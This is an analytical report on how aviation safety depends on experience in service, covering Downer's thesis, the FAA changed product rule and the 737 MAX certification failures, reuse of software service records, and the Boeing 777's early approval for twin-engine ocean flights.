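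The crash fits Downer's expectation but is weak evidence for it. Airlines operated only fourteen Concordes. Even if each had averaged one flight a day for 24 years, the fleet would have made about 120,000 flights. An aircraft with a true rate of one fatal accident in 100,000 flights would have a 30 percent chance of completing that many without a crash, so the clean record before 2000 was weak evidence of safety. The crash then made Concorde's record look far worse than that of ordinary jetliners, but a single event is also weak evidence that it was more dangerous. A chain of failures that starts with debris on a runway also looks more like one of Perrow's accidents than the result of a mistaken theory. The case does show that a small fleet accumulates few flight hours and therefore provides few lessons.

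Composites are materials such as carbon fibre set in resin, and they are lighter than aluminium for the same strength. Downer notes that manufacturers were nonetheless very slow to use them for airframes. Switching from aluminium meant giving up decades of knowledge about how it fatigues and how to inspect and repair it. When Boeing built an airliner with a largely composite structure, the 787, an early surprise came from another new feature, its high-energy batteries. Two of them caught fire shortly after the aircraft entered service, and regulators grounded the fleet. McCormick and colleagues conclude that nobody who truly understood the batteries would have put that hazard into an aircraft.

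The battery failures support the claim that novelty brings surprises, but they provide no evidence about the composite structure, whose record is still short in years. The Aloha 737 was nineteen years old when it failed, and no 787 has flown for airlines that long, since the first entered service in 2011.

One way to reduce the risk is to try new technology where failure does less harm. McCormick and colleagues suggest, for example, flying a pilotless crop-sprayer over a field that the operator keeps clear of people. The experience may then justify wider use.

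### What restraint costs, and why rules cannot secure it

Downer describes manufacturers delaying or forgoing new materials, architectures and technologies that promised a significant competitive edge. Their managers had to defend these decisions to investors without figures showing the benefit of caution. The savings from a bolder choice come quickly, while any loss of reliability may take decades to appear.

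Customers and regulators might not be able to tell from the accident record that a manufacturer has become less careful, even after 30 years. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in Littlewood and Strigini's example flies about 100 million hours in that time. If careless decisions tripled the failure rate of one critical system, from one to three failures per billion hours, the fleet would still have a 74 percent chance of no such failure in those 30 years.

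Rules cannot ensure that manufacturers limit their design changes, because someone has to judge whether a change is minor or a component is critical to safety, and the people best placed to judge usually work for the manufacturer. The National Academies committee found that manufacturers and operators knew their aircraft much better than the FAA did and had much greater access to them. Aviation law does contain tests for how much change is too much, but the 737 MAX showed what can happen when people underestimate a change.

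Restraint also allows time for experience to accumulate between changes. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts about introducing AI into aviation. One described manufacturers who spend five years researching and testing a component and then do not want to touch it "unless something really wrong happens". The same expert worried that developers of AI applications would keep releasing new versions before anyone had time to assess the last one in real use.

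These points explain why Downer took it so seriously when a door panel tore out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. He writes that when a jetliner fails because of something its manufacturer did, the cause is almost always hidden in the uncertainties of tests and models. But ordinary checks should catch missing bolts long before engineers begin to worry about one-in-a-billion events. Writing from preliminary reports, Downer took the failure as a sign that Boeing's culture had changed, and that managers trained in business had gradually displaced engineers in setting its priorities. He thought a company that fails to secure its bolts is unlikely to be making the expensive, hard-to-justify decisions that keep aircraft reliable decades later.

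Downer warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples, and the door plug failure is a single event. He gives it more weight because it followed the 737 MAX crashes and the troubles of Boeing's Starliner space capsule, though these may also have had separate causes. If he is right, the excellent record of earlier 737s offers less assurance about Boeing's newer aircraft, because that record partly reflects how cautiously the company once worked.

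### Other explanations for the safety record

Downer's account is unconventional. Hayes and Skogstad note that other writers credit redundancy and the industry's strong commitment to compliance and certification. McCormick and colleagues, who share much of Downer's caution about novelty, also give some credit to the standards for development and safety assessment.

Redundancy was already helping in the 1920s and 1930s, when engines often failed and the three-engined Junkers 52 and Ford Trimotor gave passengers a decent chance of surviving the loss of an engine. But engineers have often discovered the weak points in their backups through experience. On one airliner, an overflowing galley sink ruined all four generator control devices because they sat close together beneath it.

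Certification is similarly hard to separate from learning in service, because regulators write many of its rules in response to accidents. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* proposed standardising how manufacturers assess systems on large aircraft. Its stated aims were to reduce risks seen in past accidents and incidents and risks from new flight-control technology. A manufacturer that complies with such a rule benefits from lessons learned from other companies' failures.

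The FAA's own scrutiny is a less convincing explanation, since the agency left most of the checking to the manufacturers' engineers. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the FAA's certification work in the early 1990s. It testified that the FAA had never fully staffed a programme of in-house experts set up in 1979 and gave its staff too little technical training. Aircraft continued to become safer during those years, but the manufacturers' engineers were still doing the checks, and any harm from weak oversight might have appeared only much later.

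Better operation and training may explain more of the improvement than either. A chart from the Flight Safety Foundation (1993) shows the flight crew as the primary factor in accidents far more often than the aircraft. If most accidents begin with the crew, then better training, procedures and air traffic control could have prevented many more of them than better design.

But design may have contributed much to past progress even if it causes only a small share of accidents today. For example, an early fleet might have 50 accidents from design and 50 from crew error per million flights, and a later fleet one and seven. Design's share would fall from half to an eighth because design improved fiftyfold and crews only about sevenfold. The shares are also uncertain. GAO (1984) observed that accidents generally have several causes and could not link accidents directly to specific ones. And Downer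 is explaining only why technical failures are rare, which the share of crew errors does not address.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing accidents and serious incidents from technical causes across aircraft types:

- If Downer is right, types that depart furthest from their predecessors should have more technical surprises in their early years, under the same certification rules and with the same airlines. The rate should then fall as hours accumulate.
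- If certification does most of the work, types that met the same standard should start out with similar rates, however novel they are.
- If training and operation matter most, accidents should fall at about the same time on old and new types alike, mainly in the categories that involve crews.

It would also help to know how often investigators of technical failures found something engineers had not understood, and how often they found a known hazard that somebody had neglected.

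Fatal accidents alone are too rare to show reliably whether one aircraft type is safer than another. If two types have each flown 10 million flights, with true rates of one and three technical accidents per 10 million flights, the safer type has an 8 percent chance of three or more accidents, and the other has a 20 percent chance of one or none. Incidents are more numerous, but airlines may report them unevenly. Novel aircraft also tend to include newer safety equipment, which could hide the effect of novelty. The FAA's *Commercial Airplane Certification Process Study* (2002) found that improvement had recently slowed because the industry had already made many of the most effective changes, so a slower decline in accidents need not mean that any of the mechanisms that reduce them has stopped working.

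For now, the evidence supports a moderate version of Downer's account. Aloha, the Comet and the 787's batteries show that service reveals faults that competent testing has missed, but not how much of the overall improvement came from finding faults this way.

### Why nuclear reactors are different

Downer concludes in his book that aviation's practices transfer to other technologies much less easily than people think. Nuclear power illustrates the difficulty. By early 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, or about 130 million hours. That is not much more than the 30-year total for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example. The reactor total also covers many different designs, so a lesson from one reactor may not apply to the next.

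There have been too few accidents to learn much from, but more than the most optimistic calculations predict. By the end of March 2011, five reactor cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melt per 3,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 5,000 if the three at Fukushima count as a single event. Westinghouse calculated a rate of one melt in 2.4 million reactor-years for the AP1000, which is several hundred times lower than either.

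The industry can reasonably reply that none of the reactors that melted was an AP1000, and that a safer design should have a lower accident rate than the old average. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type very different from Western ones, and Fukushima was hit by a tsunami that most sites could never experience. Whether the record contradicts earlier predictions also depends on the rates predicted. If every reactor had a true rate of one melt accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more in 15,000 would be about 19 percent, so the record would not be surprising. If the rate were one in 100,000, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. The record therefore casts serious doubt on very low rates for the reactors that produced it, but it cannot refute a low rate for a new design.

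It also cannot confirm one. The more the industry stresses how much a new reactor differs from those that failed, the less it can rely on older reactors' years of safe operation. Near misses can supply some of the missing experience, and Downer suggests that reactor control rooms, among other workplaces, might make better use of them. They show how parts and crews behave under strain, but not how often a near miss becomes a meltdown. If fifty identical reactors ran for 60 years without a meltdown, their record would support, with 95 percent confidence, a rate below one per 1,000 reactor-years. To support Westinghouse's figure with the same confidence, they would have to run without a meltdown for about 144,000 years.

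## How do aviation regulators decide that a changed aircraft may rely on an earlier approval?

Most new airliners are revisions of older ones. A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft can usually apply to amend its type certificate instead of seeking a new one. It must then show that the changes, and the parts they affect, meet the safety regulations, while the earlier approval continues to cover the rest. Regulators decide whether the changes are too extensive for an amendment, and whether the revised aircraft must meet today's regulations or may keep to older ones.

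US manufacturers once had more freedom to choose which regulations a changed aircraft had to meet. An older rule, reproduced in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), generally let them choose between the regulations named in the original certificate and those in force when they applied. The agency replaced it in 2000 because, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, the industry was producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to approved ones. A later FAA notice with the same title (2013) added that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product.

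The replacement, usually called the changed product rule, is section 21.101 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A companion section, 21.19, covers changes too large for an amendment.

### When a change needs a new type certificate

Under section 21.19, a manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning. Such a change is called substantial. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), an advisory circular that describes one accepted way to apply the rules, counts a change as substantial if most of the evidence from the earlier approval no longer applies, so that engineers could not use the earlier models and methods to argue that the new aircraft is similar. Examples include going from four engines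 to two, from an all-metal aircraft to an all-composite one, or from subsonic to supersonic flight.

### Which regulations the changed aircraft must meet

If a change is not substantial, the manufacturer can amend the old certificate. The change and the areas it affects must normally meet the regulations in force on the date of application. The text in force on 17 August 2026, as given in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, allows earlier regulations in these cases:

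- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- Meeting the current regulation would not add materially to safety, or would be impractical.

Even then, the manufacturer cannot go back to regulations older than those in the existing certificate.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. For airliners, the FAA treats a change as significant if it lengthens the fuselage, switches the primary structure from metal to composite, or increases design weight or engine thrust by more than 10 percent. Other cases need more judgement. Cockpit touchscreens typically leave the original assumptions intact, but voice controls probably would not. A wider engine housing is significant if it affects how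 the whole aircraft performs and handles, but a small increase in width is not.

Manufacturers cannot avoid the 10 percent limit by dividing a change into steps. If they increase an aircraft's weight by 3 percent, then 4 percent, then 5 percent, without certifying it to newer regulations, the last step counts as an increase of about 12 percent. The count restarts once they certify that part of the aircraft to newer regulations.

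Applicants must sort their changes into groups. A longer fuselage, the extra weight and the more powerful engines needed to lift it belong together because they all help the aircraft carry more passengers. A new flight deck would normally form a separate group. The FAA judges the significance of each group on its own, which keeps the work manageable but makes it easier to miss problems caused by interactions between groups.

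The manufacturer then works out which areas each change affects, including unaltered parts. For instance, an additional fuel tank may change how fuel moves through the aircraft, so the existing tanks also count as affected. The 2000 rule had required manufacturers to show that the "changed product" complied. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) limited this requirement to the change and the areas it affects, and the agency presented the amendment as a clarification.

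Finally, the FAA checks that the resulting set of regulations is adequate. It can add requirements even for a change that is not significant. For example, if an old design gets a flight-critical electronic display and its original regulations did not cover lightning, the display must meet the current lightning regulations. If no regulation covers a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

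European manufacturers follow a similar process under point 21.A.101 of the European Union's certification rules. The FAA harmonised its 2016 circular with the European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities.

### How a service record can earn an exception

A manufacturer can cite service experience to argue that complying with a current regulation would add little to safety. In the FAA's view, it "makes little sense to mandate changes to well understood designs" with an acceptable record just to meet new standards. The argument fails if the FAA introduced the standard to correct a deficiency in that design.

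The manufacturer must collect accident and incident reports, repair records and warranty data, show that they represent all the relevant experience, and relate them to the particular hazard that the new regulation addresses. A large total of flight hours is not enough. The manufacturer must also analyse recurring failures and the responses to them. Data from similar aircraft can help.

The circular gives the example of an auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies an aircraft with power on the ground. Repeated failed starts can let fuel build up and catch fire, so a newer regulation requires an indicator showing the crew whether the fuel valve is open or closed. The revised aircraft keeps an old valve without one. The valve has completed over 100 million operations in service, and a new control unit aborts the start and warns the crew if the valve is in the wrong position. The manufacturer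 argues that the valve's service record and the new safeguard together provide comparable safety.

The example does not give the number of failures, and the circular sets no minimum length for a record. If there were none in 100 million operations, engineers could say with 95 percent confidence that the valve fails less than once in about 33 million operations. The FAA instead asks for "sound engineering judgment" and leaves the required amount of experience to case-by-case decisions.

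To decide whether the impracticality exception applies, the FAA compares the cost of compliance with the safety benefit. In one example, an aircraft's floor can survive the sudden loss of pressure through a hole of up to 2.65 square feet at the back and 3.65 at the front, but the current regulation requires it to survive a hole of 5.74 square feet. Large jets have had four accidents of this kind in 200 million departures. If the manufacturer builds 2,000 aircraft that each fly twice a day, they would have about one such accident every 34 years at that rate. Full compliance would require major changes to the floor beams, and the FAA accepts compliance with the older regulation.

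In another example, fuel-tank explosions caused 18 accidents in 200 million departures. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 aircraft that each fly five times a day would have an accident about every three years. Meeting the current regulation would cost little, so the FAA requires it. Both decisions assume that the new aircraft will have the same accident rate as the existing fleet, and the circular says only that there is no reason to expect a significant difference.

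### Reusing software under DO-178C

Software developers can also use a service record. They normally follow DO-178C, the 2011 successor to DO-178B, and document how they specified, reviewed and tested a program. If they want to reuse an older program that lacks some of this evidence, they may offer its "product service history" instead. The regulator can then credit them with meeting some of the standard's objectives, provided the program would be as safe as one developed in the normal way.

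Applicants first have to show which software version ran on which equipment, and for how long. They must also identify every change made during the service period and analyse its effect. An uncontrolled change can make the record unusable, because nobody can be sure which version produced it.

Operators must also have reported problems consistently, and someone must have kept the reports. A record without reported failures is of little use if crews restarted the equipment when it failed and didn't report it. The developers then separate errors in the program from hardware faults and mistaken system requirements, and establish which errors they have corrected.

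Finally, they must show that the new use resembles the old one. They compare the hardware, the inputs and the functions that were active, and check further where these differ. This comparison addresses the problem Littlewood and Strigini described, that a program that is reliable in one setting may not be as reliable in another.

Suppose 200 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with the same autopilot software. In five years they accumulate 3 million hours, but if the developers released the current version only a year ago, it has flown just 600,000 of them. Suppose also that pilots use one function only when they abandon a landing, which happens once every 600 hours. In the current version, that function has run about 1,000 times. Even if it has never failed, the record shows with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than once in about 330 uses.

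A service record is therefore most useful for functions that run continuously and whose failure would be less serious. For the most critical functions, developers still rely mainly on evidence of how they designed and tested the program.

### What the 737 MAX inherited

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. It approved the 737 MAX, the fourth generation, in March 2017 by amending that certificate. After two MAX aircraft crashed, the agency asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

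The MAX had new engines, a strengthened structure, new winglets and electronically controlled spoilers. It kept the basic layout of the older 737's electronics, in which each flight-control function has its own computer system, only loosely linked to the others. It also kept the sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Some of the regulations that applied to it dated from 1967, others from the years since, and about 40 had exceptions. For example, its cockpit alert system met only part of the latest regulation.

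Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because of the new engines' size and position, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The software was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, and it could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

### How MCAS changed during development

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed to meet the handling regulations. During flight testing, the MAX behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. The House Transportation Committee later reported that Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

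The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not consistently update its safety analyses to reflect these changes. It also found that MCAS had a predecessor on an earlier aircraft configuration, and that Boeing reused data and assumptions about that version without checking thoroughly enough that they suited the MAX.

Boeing classified the loss of MCAS as "minor". It classified one kind of MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no more than one in 10 million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of a malfunction by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. The probability of the malfunction itself could then be as high as one in 10,000. The review team thought that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and that Boeing should not have used it in this calculation.

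The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", one level below "hazardous". Boeing had tested such activations in a simulator, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause them or the other cockpit alerts that would follow.

The classification depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser only about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds. A full movement of 2.5 degrees would take just over nine seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind these times, and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took much longer to respond to abnormal events.

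### Why an unchanged sensor escaped review

Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect how they worked. Under the changed product rule, the sensors therefore counted as an unaffected area and did not need a new assessment. But MCAS depended on their readings and used only one sensor at a time.

Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in a million flight hours. On the older 737, this would set off a false stall warning, which a crew could usually manage. On the MAX, it would also make MCAS push the nose down. If one crew in ten then lost control, these failures would cause a crash every 10 million flight hours. The sensor's record on the older 737 would correctly predict how often it failed on the MAX, but not how often a failure led to a crash.

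The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified for an amended certificate. The rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, their interactions or the demands they placed on pilots. The circular's definition of a substantial change also concentrated on large structural changes and did not count changes in software or the crew's role. The team recommended that regulators consider areas "affecting a change" as well as those affected by it, and assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

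### How delegated review missed the problem

Boeing employees did much of the review of the MAX on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office supervised them. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider extensive delegation unsafe, provided the regulator remained sufficiently involved.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but separate groups received only fragments of information about it, and few of them could see how the system had changed. The supervising office had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the 737 MAX. There were also signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The FAA had been in a similar position with the 747-400's flight management system.

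Removing MCAS from the draft pilots' manual made matters worse. The FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the system, so it could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

The review team believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for a formal analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots normally use to raise the nose. The team was judging with hindsight, but its finding suggests that the FAA could have identified the danger under the existing rules.

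### Two crashes and the estimate between them

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for stopping unwanted stabiliser movement to the flight manual. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people, as DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed as safety issues the reliance of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, on a single sensor and its repeated nose-down commands.

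In December 2018, between the crashes, the FAA estimated that if MCAS were left unchanged, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. The House Transportation Committee made the estimate public a year later. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

The estimate helps explain why the agency thought it could wait. It covered an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over several decades, but only a few hundred were then in service. If the risk was proportional to the number of aircraft flying, the estimate implied a less than 1 percent chance of another crash in the next three months. The second crash happened within about that time, which was strong evidence, though not proof, that the true risk was much higher. Even the risk the FAA had estimated was very high for a single system on a modern airliner.

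The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, and the aircraft did not return to service for 20 months.

### What inherited approval gains and loses

The best argument for amending old certificates is that it lets manufacturers keep reliable systems, since a regulation that forces engineers to redesign them may introduce an unknown hazard. Easier approval can also bring improvements to passengers sooner, because a manufacturer that had to recertify the whole aircraft might keep building the old one instead.

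A new type certificate would not necessarily have prevented the MAX crashes. Boeing could have put the same software on a new aircraft, with the same assumptions about pilots and the same delegated review. The 787 needed a new type certificate, and its batteries still caught fire. Requiring new certificates more often would also spread the FAA's limited staff across many systems that have caused no trouble.

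Inherited approval gives manufacturers a reason to describe a change as small. According to minutes cited by the House Transportation Committee, participants in a 2013 Boeing meeting warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training.

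This incentive can make the predecessor's service record less informative, even if the two aircraft seem more alike. If the new aircraft has to fly like its predecessor, engineers may add software that hides a difference from the pilots, and that software can introduce a failure that the predecessor never had.

The MAX is therefore a stronger reason to examine how old and new parts interact than to abandon inherited approval. Regulators should rely on an unchanged part's record only if its failure would have the same consequences in the changed aircraft.

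### The reforms since 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restricted what the FAA could delegate and gave the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The Act also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. In January 2024, the FAA proposed detailed rules for these disclosures, covering both new and amended type certificates.

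The Act also set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two more versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, used the older system and were not yet certified. In December 2022, Congress exempted them but required additional safety features. Supporters argued that pilots would be safer with the same alerts across the whole MAX family, although the exemption also kept a system that Congress had recently judged out of date.

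Section 117 of the Act told the FAA to re-examine the changed product rule with foreign regulators. One of their proposals, set out in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), was to compare a revised aircraft with the design that first received a type certificate, or with a later version that had met all the regulations of its time without exceptions. This would make it harder for a design to change almost completely through a series of modest revisions in which each replacement part is reviewed but nobody has to reconsider the whole aircraft. For example, if each new generation keeps 70 percent of the evidence from the one before, the fourth will retain only about a third of the original evidence.

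Congress had also asked whether type certificates should have an age limit, after which manufacturers could no longer amend them. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, studied the idea for the FAA and advised against it after weighing the costs and benefits. It suggested instead identifying the regulations most critical to safety and allowing less negotiation over those. This seems a better response to the MAX than an age limit, because the fatal defect came from new software using an old sensor, and the certificate's age alone would not have identified it.

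Aviation Daily's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025. But in late May 2026 the FAA still listed the 2016 circular as active, and in mid-August the eCFR still showed the old tests for a significant change.

An FAA advisory committee has been trying to define the rule's main terms. Its latest proposals, in the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), include a repeated check for affected areas and a way for the public to comment when the FAA grants exceptions for impracticality. The committee also supports comparing a revised aircraft with a fixed reference design, but would not treat a change in design, power, thrust or weight as substantial based on that factor alone. It simplified one definition after foreign regulators warned in August 2025 that the earlier version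 was complex and imprecise, and could lead the FAA to classify fewer changes as significant.

The FAA is also under pressure to approve aircraft faster. AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal* reports industry executives' complaints that the stricter reviews, though justified after the crashes, now risk slowing innovation. On 26 June 2026, the FAA published a separate proposal to modernise airliner regulations. It expects the changes to reduce the time and cost of certifying new and changed aircraft without reducing safety. Updated regulations could reduce the need for exemptions and special conditions, but they would not by themselves ensure that anyone examines how a new function uses an old part.

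## Can testing replace years of service? The case of twin-engine ocean flights

A twin-engine aircraft that loses an engine over the ocean depends on the other one until it reaches an airport. Regulators used to let a new twin fly far from land only after its engines had run reliably for years on shorter routes. In 1995 the FAA made an exception for the Boeing 777, permitting it to cross oceans before it had carried a paying passenger. Boeing offered tests, analysis and lessons from its earlier aircraft in place of a service record.

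Since 1953, US airlines have needed special permission to fly twin-engine planes more than 60 minutes from an airport, at single-engine speed, according to a timeline in Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018). Airlines call flights beyond that limit ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations. The limit dates from the age of piston engines, when crews crossing the Atlantic on four engines routinely shut one down, according to FlightGlobal. Jet engines proved much more reliable. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency relaxed the limit in steps, to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

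Approval depends largely on the in-flight shutdown rate. Regulators divide the number of shutdowns in a fleet over 12 months by the hours its engines ran. A shutdown counts even if the pilot switches an engine off briefly and it then runs normally. A hundred twins that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year, so a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours would mean about seven shutdowns. Engineers can therefore measure this rate in service, unlike a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

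### Three ways to qualify

*Appendix K* of the FAA's airliner regulations lets manufacturers of twin-engine planes choose among three methods. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, still listed all three in September 2026.

Under the service-experience method, aircraft of the same type with the same engines must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours worldwide. Their shutdown rate must be no more than 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 for longer ones. If the rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer must also list corrections that would bring it down to 0.02. The FAA may accept fewer hours if the manufacturer can cite compensating factors, such as experience on another aircraft, but a significant share of the hours must still come from the new aircraft.

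An engine type that shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 hours. A type with twice that rate would have about ten, with only a 7 percent chance of five or fewer. The required hours are therefore enough to identify most engine types that are much worse than the limit.

The early method requires no service at all by the new aircraft, but three of its steps draw on older ones:

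- The manufacturer must review relevant problems on its previous airliners and show how it has prevented them on the new one. It must include similar equipment on other manufacturers' aircraft, as far as it can reasonably get the information.
- It must design the engines and their supporting systems to prevent shutdowns. It can use service experience on other aircraft to show that it has done so, as well as tests and analysis.
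- Failures during the flight tests must be similar in type and frequency to those expected on aircraft already approved for ETOPS.

The other steps are mostly tests. Engineers run an engine on the ground, take it apart completely and inspect it. They test any technology that is new to the company. Test crews then fly diversions of the maximum length, some on one engine, and leave the aircraft in humid weather before long flights at cold, high altitudes. The manufacturer must track and resolve the problems that come up, and must keep reporting problems to the FAA after approval.

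The combined method requires 15,000 engine-hours in service. The manufacturer must also meet the early method's requirements, except that a shorter flight test replaces the main flight demonstration.

### The chance of losing both engines

A simple calculation shows why the limits are so low. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour and T the length of the diversion in hours. A twin has two engines, so the chance that one stops in any given hour is about 2r. The chance that the other stops before the aircraft lands is about rT. Multiplying them gives the chance, per flight hour, of losing both:

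2r × rT = 2r²T

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, r is 0.00002. One engine stops about once in 25,000 flight hours. During a three-hour diversion, the other has a chance of 0.00006, or about one in 17,000, of stopping too. The aircraft would therefore lose both about once in 420 million flight hours. The same formula gives these estimates for the other limits:

| Diversion time | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Loss of both engines |
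|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | once in 100 million flight hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | once in 420 million flight hours |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | once in 1.25 billion flight hours |

These estimates are probably too high for unrelated failures. They assume the aircraft is always at its maximum distance from an airport, and that engines stop as often in cruise as on the rest of the flight, although most shutdowns happen during take-off and climb. A crew with only one engine left would also be reluctant to shut it down over a low-oil warning. On the other hand, that engine has to work harder than usual.

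The more important assumption is that the engines fail independently, but a single cause may stop both. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the aircraft would lose both about once in 25 million flight hours, roughly 17 times as often as the formula predicts for a three-hour diversion. The FAA cites two twin-engine aircraft that ran out of fuel and had to land without power, one in 1983 because ground staff had loaded too little fuel, and the other in 2001 because of a leak the crew did not know about. Both landed safely, which the agency admitted was extremely lucky. Reliable engines would not have helped either aircraft, so the 2007 rule requires a low-fuel warning early enough for a safe diversion. It also limits maintenance on both engines during the same visit, in case a mechanic makes the same mistake on both.

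### Boeing's case for the 777

Before the 777, a new twin-engine jet normally had to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours to qualify for 120-minute diversions, then fly under that limit for at least a year to qualify for 180 minutes. Boeing wanted 180 minutes from the start because the 777 was meant for long routes. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet* said that without ETOPS approval the transpacific market would be closed to the plane.

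In The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993), two Boeing managers answered critics who objected that a second engine might fail. They replied that no twin-engine jetliner had ever had an accident because one engine was shut down and the other then failed. Boeing's 767 had made 312,000 ETOPS flights, with 15 engine shutdowns during the extended part of the route, and all 15 aircraft had landed safely.

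Those 15 safe landings are weak evidence about the second engine, because they show with 95 percent confidence only that it fails after fewer than about 18 percent of first-engine shutdowns. The stronger evidence was that so few 767s had lost even one engine. But that evidence was about the 767, and the 777 needed new, more powerful engines.

Critics also wanted the 777 to prove itself on thousands of shorter flights, because new aircraft tend to have faults that appear only in service. The managers replied that three 777s would each make 1,000 test flights, the equivalent of a year of airline service. They promised more than 70 new tests of the engines and 140 of other systems, so that engineers could find most problems before passengers boarded.

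The FAA was reluctant at first but issued special conditions for early approval in May 1994. It did so partly because several recent aircraft with new or heavily modified engines had had few problems in certification and had been very reliable from their first day in service. The agency was thus using the record of earlier development programmes to decide how far to trust the next one. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), which reproduce most of the original requirements, also required Boeing to assess the relevant problems on its previous aircraft, system by system.

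Engineers ran one engine of each type on the ground through 3,000 simulated flights. Boeing's data showed that 95 percent of new, significant kinds of engine failure appeared within that many flights, so the length of the test also came from service records. The other 5 percent could still appear later.

A 777 then made 1,000 test flights with Pratt & Whitney engines. Guy Norris reported in Flight International that United Airlines flew 90 of them as a simulated airline service, and that crews shut down engines in flight and flew for three hours on the remaining one. The FAA approved this version on 30 May 1995, and United planned its first passenger flight for 7 June. Versions with General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines followed in October 1996, after their own tests.

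Some pilots and passenger groups still objected, though the International Airline Passengers Association was satisfied. The more cautious European regulators had said they would allow no more than 120 minutes at first, and would require 50,000 engine-hours in service before approving the General Electric version for 180 minutes.

The critics were right that 1,000 flights could not measure the shutdown rate. Most of the flights were shorter than two hours, but even if they had averaged two hours, they would have provided only 4,000 engine-hours. An engine with five times the permitted rate would have had a 67 percent chance of completing them without a shutdown. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, Boeing would have needed about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown.

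### What happened in service

The FAA reviewed the results in the Federal Register (2003). None of the three engine types had a shutdown in its first year. The highest 12-month shutdown rates over the next few years were 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney, 0.021 for General Electric and 0.016 for Rolls-Royce. The FAA described all three as within the limit of 0.02, although General Electric's was slightly above it for one month.

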